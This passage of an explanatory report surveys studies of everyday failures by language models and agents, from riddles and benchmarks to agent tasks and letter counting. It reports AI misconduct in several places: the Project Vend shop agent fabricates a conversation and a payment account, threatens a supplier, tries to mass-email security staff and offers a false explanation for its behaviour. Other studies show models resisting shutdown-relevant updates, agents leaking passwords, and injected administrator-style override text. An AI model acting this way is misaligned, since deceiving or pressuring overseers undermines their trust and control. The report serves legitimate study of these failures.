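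It is also unclear what caused GPT-4's errors. The researchers describe the variations as differing only in their numbers, but the order of brothers and sisters changes too. Neither change should matter to someone with a general method.

### Reasoning models

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did much better. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on the friends version and two harder problems, because the original was public by then and might have been in their training data. On these three problems, the largest ordinary models averaged well below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were above 70%.

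The results were still uneven. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of advanced high-school problems, but 58.8% on the friends problem. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. Related models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters scored above 10% on the friends problem, so the 0.3% may be peculiar to the 32B model. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also reports large swings in the scores of "distilled" models, which learn from another model's written reasoning, although these models did much better than earlier ordinary ones.

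One of the largest swings in accuracy came on a problem in which Alice has three male colleagues and M female ones. One of the women, Matilda, also works with Bob's group, and the question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. Only M changes between versions. O3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when M was 1 but less than 10% when M was 6. O1-preview also did better with M = 1, by more than 20 percentage points. The M = 6 version may be somewhat harder, because the solver has to work out that Matilda is one of the six and leave her out of the count, whereas with M = 1 she has to be Alice's only female colleague. That difference is probably not enough to explain all of o3-mini's drop.

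### Did the problem leak into training?

Nezhurina and colleagues published the original problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, was nearly always right on all four variations and on a version with Bob in place of Alice. It did badly on a version that was not yet public, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, since Bob is her brother too.

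The researchers suspect that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. To find out whether a leak could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary instructions mixed with generated examples of the problem, including the four test variations. Llama's score rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most of these variations. The gain carried over to the version with Bob in place of Alice, but the model still did poorly on the version with both.

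This shows that a leak could explain Claude's results, but not that one happened. Claude was released only about a month after the problem was published, so the problem would have had to enter quite late in training. Claude could also have learned from similar puzzles about siblings that were already online. Either way, doing well on the public version was poor evidence that a model could solve the other version.

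### Riddles with the trick removed

If a model has memorized the solution to a famous problem, making the problem easier can make the model do worse. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and the solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, but proving it takes some thought. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

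Models from 2024 and early 2025 did well on the original puzzles but often failed the easy versions, sometimes by reusing steps from the original solutions. The researchers also moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these than on the versions with familiar wording. The logic was the same, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle must have caused some of the errors.

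*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 30 riddles and more recent models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered six riddles.

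The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten of the models' errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick.

The researchers then gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get that riddle right and the altered version wrong.

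The altered riddles are slightly misleading, because people don't usually ask how something is possible unless it seems strange. But the human participants read the same wording and mostly answered literally. The scoring also accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid, and the main result held under stricter scoring. A more serious limitation is that all nine models answered with thinking switched off. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91% right overall and usually noticed when the trick was missing, so not all recent models have this weakness.

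### The 15 puzzle

A model can also have odd gaps in its abilities without memorizing any answers. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a kind of sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, the number of each tile moved, and a period once the puzzle was solved. A "teacher" program produced these sentences by solving a million random boards. The model, which has the same basic design as those behind ChatGPT, trained only on these sentences and learned to predict the next symbol.

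The model made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed the last two. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorized the solutions.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did much the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

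The cause lies in the training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards has about a 72% chance (e^(−1/3)) of containing none. The training data included nearly solved positions at the end of every solution, but only as the result of a long series of moves, and almost certainly never written out as starting boards. A method that works only from scrambled starts therefore fit the data about as well as one that works from any start.

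More testing on random boards would not have revealed the problem. Bhatia calculates that someone who generated new puzzles every second would wait about eight thousand years to see one of the easy boards the model failed on. People would naturally try those boards, so this is an extreme case of the mismatch between test prompts and real requests.

The experiment shows that learning to imitate correct solutions can lead to nearly perfect scores on typical cases and confident failure on the easiest ones. But it can't show what causes large language models' mistakes, because they learn from far more varied material and most also go through reinforcement learning.

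### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and reviewed every one where at least one model's answer differed from the official answer. They corrected wrong official answers and removed flawed questions, such as one that began with ten cow stalls and later had twenty. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks because a perfect model should score 100%.

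GSM-Symbolic takes its problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Removing 26 flawed questions from a sample of 300 GSM8K questions lowered the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures had come from bad questions or answers. Such flaws accounted for 77% of the apparent failures on SVAMP, another set of word problems, but only 5% on a set of high-school math problems.

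The remaining errors were genuine model mistakes. OpenAI's o1, at its highest effort setting, still missed two of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions. Most models also failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink," taking "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee. Some errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

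The cleaning could have missed errors in questions where every model agreed with the official answer, because nobody inspected those. The sets are also small. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 150 questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are weak evidence about current models.

### One hundred problems, 4,473 tests

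*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) uses altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote these versions at five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth, leaving 4,473. Six of the seven kinds of change keep the answer the same. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the correct response is to say so.

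Golsefid measures stability by giving more weight to tests with larger changes:

stability = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the share of the text that changed in test i, and sᵢ is the score for the answer, usually 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose a model passes a test with 10% of the text changed and fails one with 40% changed. Its accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
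| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing errors | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |
| Unanswerable question | 0.695 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.768 |

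A second measure, the collapse point, is the lowest severity at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. For o4-mini, that threshold is about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini never collapsed under the first five kinds of change. GPT-4o mini collapsed when irrelevant sentences were added at the lowest severity.

All four models performed much worse under conflicting instructions, but this is weaker evidence that they lack a general method. At the highest level, the added text imitates an administrator's command to override the task, and a model that follows it may still be able to solve the problem.

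The results on unanswerable questions are more worrying. The models noticed missing information 92% to 95% of the time. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini pointed this out in 7% or 8% of cases and otherwise did the arithmetic, much as models did with the sand in the open funnel. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at the ordinary problems, did so in 47%. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still noticed missing information. An automatic grader scored these answers, and Golsefid did not check its scores against human ones.

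### Newer models

Harmless changes probably affect the newest models much less than they affected GPT-4 in 2023. Rewording and formatting barely affected o4-mini, released in 2025, and later models are much stronger at mathematics. However, none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so this is an inference.

Models from early 2026 still sometimes missed changes that should have altered their answers. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave twelve models multiple-choice questions and then added a fact that made a different option correct. On everyday common-sense questions, models that had first been right kept their old answer 15.1% of the time on average, with rates of 10.7% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human reviewers found about 6% of a sample of items invalid, so flawed questions could account for a good part of rates this low.

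Models kept their old answer an average of 32.4% of the time on questions about safety, such as whether to shut down a process that has started to cause harm. Some of this came from treating the new information as unreliable. In a follow-up with seven models, the rate was 25.0% under the normal prompt and 22.5% when the prompt described the update as verified. It rose to 44.4% when the prompt called the update unverified, though keeping the old answer may be reasonable in that case. Telling the models to work out the best option again lowered the rate only to 19.9%.

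## Agents given ordinary work

Most of the tests described so far require a single answer from the model. An agent may need many steps to book a table or pay a bill, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Agents have become much better at such multi-step work but still fail often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 65.7% and takes about 75 minutes.

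### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. By the same formula, if an OSWorld task took 100 steps and the agent had to get them all right, a success rate of 72.6% would imply about 99.7% accuracy per step.

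Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the chance of finishing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to about 90%, the same gain as making a tenth as many errors. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and a repair can cause a new error, as when a coding agent fixes one bug but brings back another.

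Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes one error per 100 steps on average. If the errors occur independently, 37% of 100-step tasks contain none. If they come in groups of five, because one misunderstanding leads to four more mistakes, about 82% contain none. More tasks succeed, but those that fail contain more errors.

In programming, many failures do seem to start with a misunderstanding or a bad plan. For *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempt 100 problems from real software projects three times, then examined by hand the 243 of the 900 attempts that failed. The models rarely failed to find the faulty part of the program. They went wrong most often in choosing a repair and working out its logic, and next most often in understanding the problem.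 Sometimes they trusted a user's guess about the cause too much. An agent with the wrong plan can carry out every later step perfectly and still fail, so the pⁿ formula is only a rough guide to such tasks.

### Average success and consistency

The same arithmetic applies when someone gives an agent the same errand every week. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight weeks in a row is only 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

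Researchers call the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed pass^k. The more forgiving pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. If an agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ, and its attempts at that task are independent, then over a whole benchmark

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ,

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

When k is 1, both equal the average success rate.

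Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while another might always succeed on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other ten. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the erratic agent and 90% for the steady one. A user can learn which ten tasks not to give the steady agent. Giving the erratic agent a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 99%, but this helps only if the user can tell that the first attempt failed.

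### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured average success and consistency on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The November version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. A December revision added seven models and brought the total to 84,600 attempts. Each model tried each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort in each of five harnesses, except for one model that ran in only four.

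The tasks are based on about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. A program grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 large groups. Developers then built tasks from such scenarios, adding the kind of files a user might have on a computer. A typical task has a 43-word request and 188 files, some of them out of date or irrelevant. Some tasks also include phishing emails. Two senior reviewers had to accept each finished task.

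In one task, an agent has to choose a restaurant for four people after work. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email says it is closed for a private event. Baan Thai has a table available, but at the wrong branch. One guest can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and the host has to be back online by 8:45. The right choice is Kesar Kitchen, which has confirmed a booking and noted both allergies.

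In the November version, agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task. The request also asked which files had settled the budget and timing, and 331 attempts failed only because the answer did not name all of those files. Similar criteria appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so the pass rates probably understate how often agents make the right decision. They are closer to a measure of how often an agent does everything the user asked.

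Grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the tasks, and automatic checks graded the other ten. Human annotators who did not see its verdicts agreed with it on 250 of 278 sampled criteria, including 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Grading errors add up across a task's criteria, much as agents' errors do. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an agent had met, perfect work on a task with eight criteria would fail about 15% of the time. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole tasks, so the actual effect is unknown.

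The table gives results, in percent, for ten of the 19 models. The first two columns are averages across the harnesses, and the third shows the worst and best harness for each model.

| Model | One attempt passes | All three pass | Range across harnesses | Fails a safety criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 | 55.4–65.3 | 9.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 60.0–65.3 | 12.2 |
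| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 45.8 | 53.2–64.7 | 9.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8 | 46.7 | 56.6–60.6 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 44.8 | 54.1–63.7 | 20.6 |
| Hy4 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 46.0–54.8 | 15.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 26.0 | 38.1–56.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 45.1–49.3 | 16.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 19.4 | 30.2–39.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 8.5 | 15.1–21.3 | 20.6 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, at 62.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, all three attempts would have passed about 24% of the time and at least one would have passed about 95% of the time. The actual figures were 48.8% and 75.1%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. All three attempts failed in about a quarter of the sets, and the results were mixed in another quarter. Trying again can help with the mixed sets, but it helps much less than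 it would if errors were independent.

Of the 19 models, 18 did better at their highest reasoning effort setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, the best result at the highest setting. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell by 4.1 points.

### How much the harness matters

The average success rate of the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses varied only from 42.2% to 44.7%, depending on the harness. For a single model, however, the best and worst harness typically differed by 8.3 points. These differences largely cancel out in the averages because a harness that suits one model may not suit another. Among the five best models, the choice of harness mattered slightly more than the choice of model, with success rates typically spanning 9.6 points across harnesses and 7.9 points across models.

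Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, passed 56.0% of its attempts in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Much of that gap may have little to do with the model's judgment. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its attempts failed every criterion, compared with none in Pi. Koc and colleagues treat failing every criterion as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. Gemini 4 Carbon had a similar problem in both Pi and Claude Code. The data don't show whether the model, the harness or the servers caused these failures, but someone who tested a model in only one harness could easily blame the model.

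The harness can also affect how often a model makes a particular mistake. In the restaurant task, missing sources were the only reason GPT-6.1 Sol failed in eight of nine attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in one of nine in OpenClaw. Switching harnesses changed both the instructions and the tools, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Several of the researchers also maintain OpenClaw, although it did not clearly perform best overall.

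### The commonest errors

Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of attempts. Even when they met every correctness criterion, they failed a safety criterion 11.2% of the time. "Safety" here is broad and includes privacy, double payments and missed family commitments.

Koc and colleagues plan to release a set of tasks, and for 17 of them they list the safety criteria that agents failed most often. In one task, agents failed to plan properly around a child's school pickup between 3:45 and 4:10 in 76% of attempts. In 40% of attempts at another, they recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a payment that included the wrong month's charges. In a third, they failed 39% of the time, for example by failing to reject a saved train page from an earlier trip. Agents also left passwords or private details in files meant for other people and, when scheduling with a clinic,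 offered times that clashed with work or family commitments.

Many of these errors involve a hidden constraint, as in the car wash question. The request doesn't mention the school pickup, so the agent has to find it among a couple of hundred files, and other files may contradict it.

The 17.1% does not measure actual harm, because an agent can fail the pickup criterion just by leaving the pickup out of its plan, and a real parent would probably remember it. Human annotators also confirmed only 10 of the judge's 17 sampled safety failures, though the sample is very small. On the other hand, a single figure can hide how serious the worst failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. ShellBench counts both a missed citation and a duplicate payment as a failed task.

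### How far the tasks represent real use

ShellBench is more realistic than most agent benchmarks because it starts from real requests to assistants, but the finished tasks don't fully represent those requests. The researchers used only the largest groups of requests, so unusual ones are probably missing. Developers then invented the files and added conflicts between them. Reviewers considered difficulty when choosing tasks, and every task counts equally, however often people make that kind of request.

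The people who shared their requests may not be typical either, and the researchers can't publish the requests for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check how well the tasks match them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5%, but its failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower than 37.5%, since many requests involve no contradictory records and few users check whether an answer names every source. The comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures, although differences of a point or so at the top of the table mean little. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

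### Is consistency keeping up with average success?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy and found that it had improved more slowly. Models that reason before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't, but they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. Larger models generally did better on robustness, safety and calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). They were often less consistent, possibly because a more capable model can find more ways to attempt the same task, and some of them fail.

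Agents' confidence had generally become better at separating their successes from their failures on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but not noticeably on GAIA, whose questions require browsing and working with files. If confidence separated the two well, a user could check only the doubtful results.

That work dates from February 2026. ShellBench has results for later models, but a rise in pass^k, the rate of success on all k attempts, doesn't by itself show that a model has become steadier. From GPT-6 Luna to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the success rate for one attempt rises by 17 points and the rate for all three attempts rises by 11. From Kimi to GPT-6 Astra, the gains are 27 and 29 points. Arithmetic alone would produce roughly this pattern, because the cube of a probability grows slowly when the probability is small and faster as it increases, and a perfect agent would score 100% on both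 measures.

Comparing models with similar averages is more informative. Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by only 0.4 points on single attempts, but Opus passes all three attempts more often (29.4% versus 26.0%). GPT-6.2 Astra trails GPT-6.1 Sol by 2.6 points on single attempts but leads it slightly on all three. These differences are modest, and the comparison covers models available at about the same time, so it can't establish a trend over the years. The two studies do support measuring consistency separately, because a good average doesn't guarantee it.

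### When the tools fail

Benchmarks usually give agents tools that work. In ordinary use, a website may time out, a password may expire, or a database may return last week's figures. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, added such faults to existing benchmarks of customer service and tool use and tested seven open models on ten groups of tasks.

The faults came in nine kinds. Six gave the agent an error message or an obviously broken response, such as a timeout or a rejected login. The other three were silent, meaning the tool seemed to work but returned incomplete, outdated or false information. Each tool use had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per task and two in a row from the same tool.

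Success rates fell with faulty tools in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group. The small model Qwen3-4B had the largest drop, from 71.9% to 25.2% on a set of retail requests. The strongest models on a set of telephone-support tasks, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, succeeded about 90% of the time with working tools and about 70% with faulty ones. The one improvement, on a set of only 50 tasks, was probably due to chance, as were some of the smaller drops.

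Chen and colleagues chose a 40% fault rate as a severe test, and it is far higher than most users would meet. They also tested Qwen3-4B at lower rates on 402 retail tasks. It completed about 64% of them when its tools worked, 53% when 5% of calls failed, and 49% when 10% failed. Even a 5% fault rate matters over a long task, because an agent that makes ten calls has a 40% chance of meeting at least one fault.

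An agent should try again if the problem is temporary, look for another tool that does the same job if one has stopped working, and stop and tell the user if nothing can work. The researchers controlled which of these situations an agent faced, so that it could not look skilled just because a fault cleared. But they could not properly score the last situation, because the benchmarks give no credit for stopping.

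They then gave Qwen3-4B notes on which tools could replace each other, when to retry, and how often agents had previously recovered from each kind of fault. Its success rate at the severe setting rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. Adding reinforcement learning on tasks with faults raised the rate to 40.8%, and performance with working tools hardly changed. In a separate comparison, standard retraining without the notes made almost no difference.

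The notes helped most when the agent received a clear error message. Advice on when to retry can't help much if the agent sees no sign of an error, and when a tool returned false information, the notes lowered the success rate slightly, from 33.8% to 29.2%.

The study used only artificial faults and did not include any leading commercial models, which may recover better. Each retrained model also came from a single training run. But the study shows that an agent's score with perfect tools can be a poor predictor of how it will do with ordinary ones.

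### Project Vend, a shop run by Claude

Benchmarks end after one task, but many jobs go on for weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which a model ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging system. Andon Labs, which organized the experiment with Anthropic, restocked the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesalers.

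Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where they were free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

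Claudius lost the most money on tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius bought a large number and sold them at a loss because it had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius praised the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Errors can persist like this over a long job because a model doesn't learn from a conversation as an employee would. The agent has to record a decision in its notes and then act on it later. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase.

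On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually settled on the false explanation that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

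Some of these failures don't count as everyday failures, because the staff were trying to trick the shopkeeper for fun. But it turned down $85 of profit and invented a payment account without being tricked.

### Changes to the shop

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got better tools. Its inventory system now showed what it had paid for each item, and it could keep customer records, set reminders and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the answers were more realistic.

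The business did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most useful changes. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom products such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which made a decent profit. It even sold some kinds of tungsten cube at a profit, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

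A third agent, named Seymour Cash, was less successful. It acted as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole price of an item. Much of the generosity had moved from discounts to refunds and credits, so counting only discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved. Cash denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

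Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash and Claudius used the same model, so they shared many blind spots. Until the staff changed their instructions, the two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

New errors appeared as the agents took on new kinds of business. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the idea, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds, but it canceled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote on the chief executive's name and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the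 actual chief executive.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same period. Anthropic notes that its staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same. To find more demanding customers, Anthropic gave a version of the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

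In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop of its own in San Francisco, Andon Market, which sells books, candles and tungsten cubes. Keegan (2026), in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, reports that the company signed a three-year lease and put an AI system called Luna in charge. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to an SFGATE article summarized in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this is Luna's fault, because new shops often lose money in their first months and there is no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with.

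## What happens when a specific failure is patched

At Claudius's shop, discounts fell once another agent had to approve them, but refunds tripled. Patches to models can have similar side effects, and some work only for the question that prompted them. In *Whack-A-Mole*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis describes an early case in verse. In April 2023 Yejin Choi, also a computer scientist, told GPT that five wet shirts had dried in the sun in five hours and asked how long thirty would take. The model answered thirty hours, although shirts dry side by side, so thirty would also take five hours.

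By June the model got this question right. Choi then asked how long twenty pieces of clothing take if five take ten hours, and the model answered forty hours. Two months later it got that right too, but it answered that two shirts take six hours if one takes three.

All three wrong answers come from the same mistake of scaling the drying time with the number of items. Davis concludes that a model often learns to answer "only that specific task." A poem about a few conversations is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that OpenAI patched anything on purpose. But later cases with better records follow a similar pattern.

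### Where a developer can make a patch

A developer can intervene at several points between the training data and the finished answer.

| Patch | What it changes | How far it reaches | Typical side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed answer | The product gives a prepared reply to a question it recognizes | That question and perhaps close rewordings | Similar questions still fail |
| System prompt line | The instructions the model reads before each request | Every request in products that use the prompt | The line affects requests it was not meant for |
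| New training examples | The model itself, through requests paired with desired answers | Requests that resemble the examples, in every product | Over-correction, if no example shows when to hold back |
| Changed reward | Which of its own attempts the model becomes more likely to repeat | Potentially everything the model writes | Accidental habits that earn the reward spread |
| Rollback | The whole model, prompt or harness, which returns to an earlier version | Everything that changed since that version | Old problems return and newer improvements disappear |

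Repeating the original question can't distinguish a good patch from a bad one. Suppose a patch makes a product always answer "three" when someone asks how many Rs are in "strawberry." Asking about "cranberry" shows whether the fix carries over to similar cases. Asking about the misspelling "strawbery," which has two Rs, shows whether it over-corrects. To find regressions, the developer also has to repeat tests of unrelated tasks that the old version did well.

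### How tokens hide letters

In 2024, counting the Rs in "strawberry" became the best-known example of an everyday failure because models kept answering two. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time.

The usual explanation concerns tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the common way of choosing them. A program starts with single characters, finds the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times, so frequent words and word parts become single tokens. GPT-4 has about 100,000 different tokens.

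The model receives each token only as an identification number. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4 gets "strawberry" as three tokens, "str," "aw" and "berry." The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that it contains two Rs. To count the Rs correctly, the model must have learned from its training text that "str" has one, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, and it must then add them up.

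The split also changes with capitals, spaces and punctuation. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways the word can appear, such as in capitals or after a bracket, which together use 22 different tokens. The model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

Yank-Jacobs finds this explanation unconvincing because "strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens must be familiar. But a model can learn how a token is used without learning how it is spelled, since ordinary text rarely spells out common words. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained models on 19 artificial tasks involving single characters. The ability appeared suddenly and late in training, which fits the idea that tokens make spelling slow to learn.

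*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on counting the characters in a string. With thinking off and no worked examples in the prompt, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but on only 46.2% of words that took six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, which could explain part of the drop, so the researchers compared English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings average 1.9 letters per token, compared with 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters. Across all tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference.

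Tokens are probably only part of the explanation, since a model that can spell a word correctly can still miscount its letters. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting a letter depended strongly on how often the letter occurred in the word, and less on how the word was split into tokens.

### From "strawberry" to "cranberry"

On April 28, 2026, OpenAI announced on X that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the Rs in "strawberry." Users soon replied with "cranberry," which also has three. One posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one R, and 9to5Google reports that it gave this answer repeatedly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 counted three Rs in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry," and that ChatGPT admitted the mistake when questioned.

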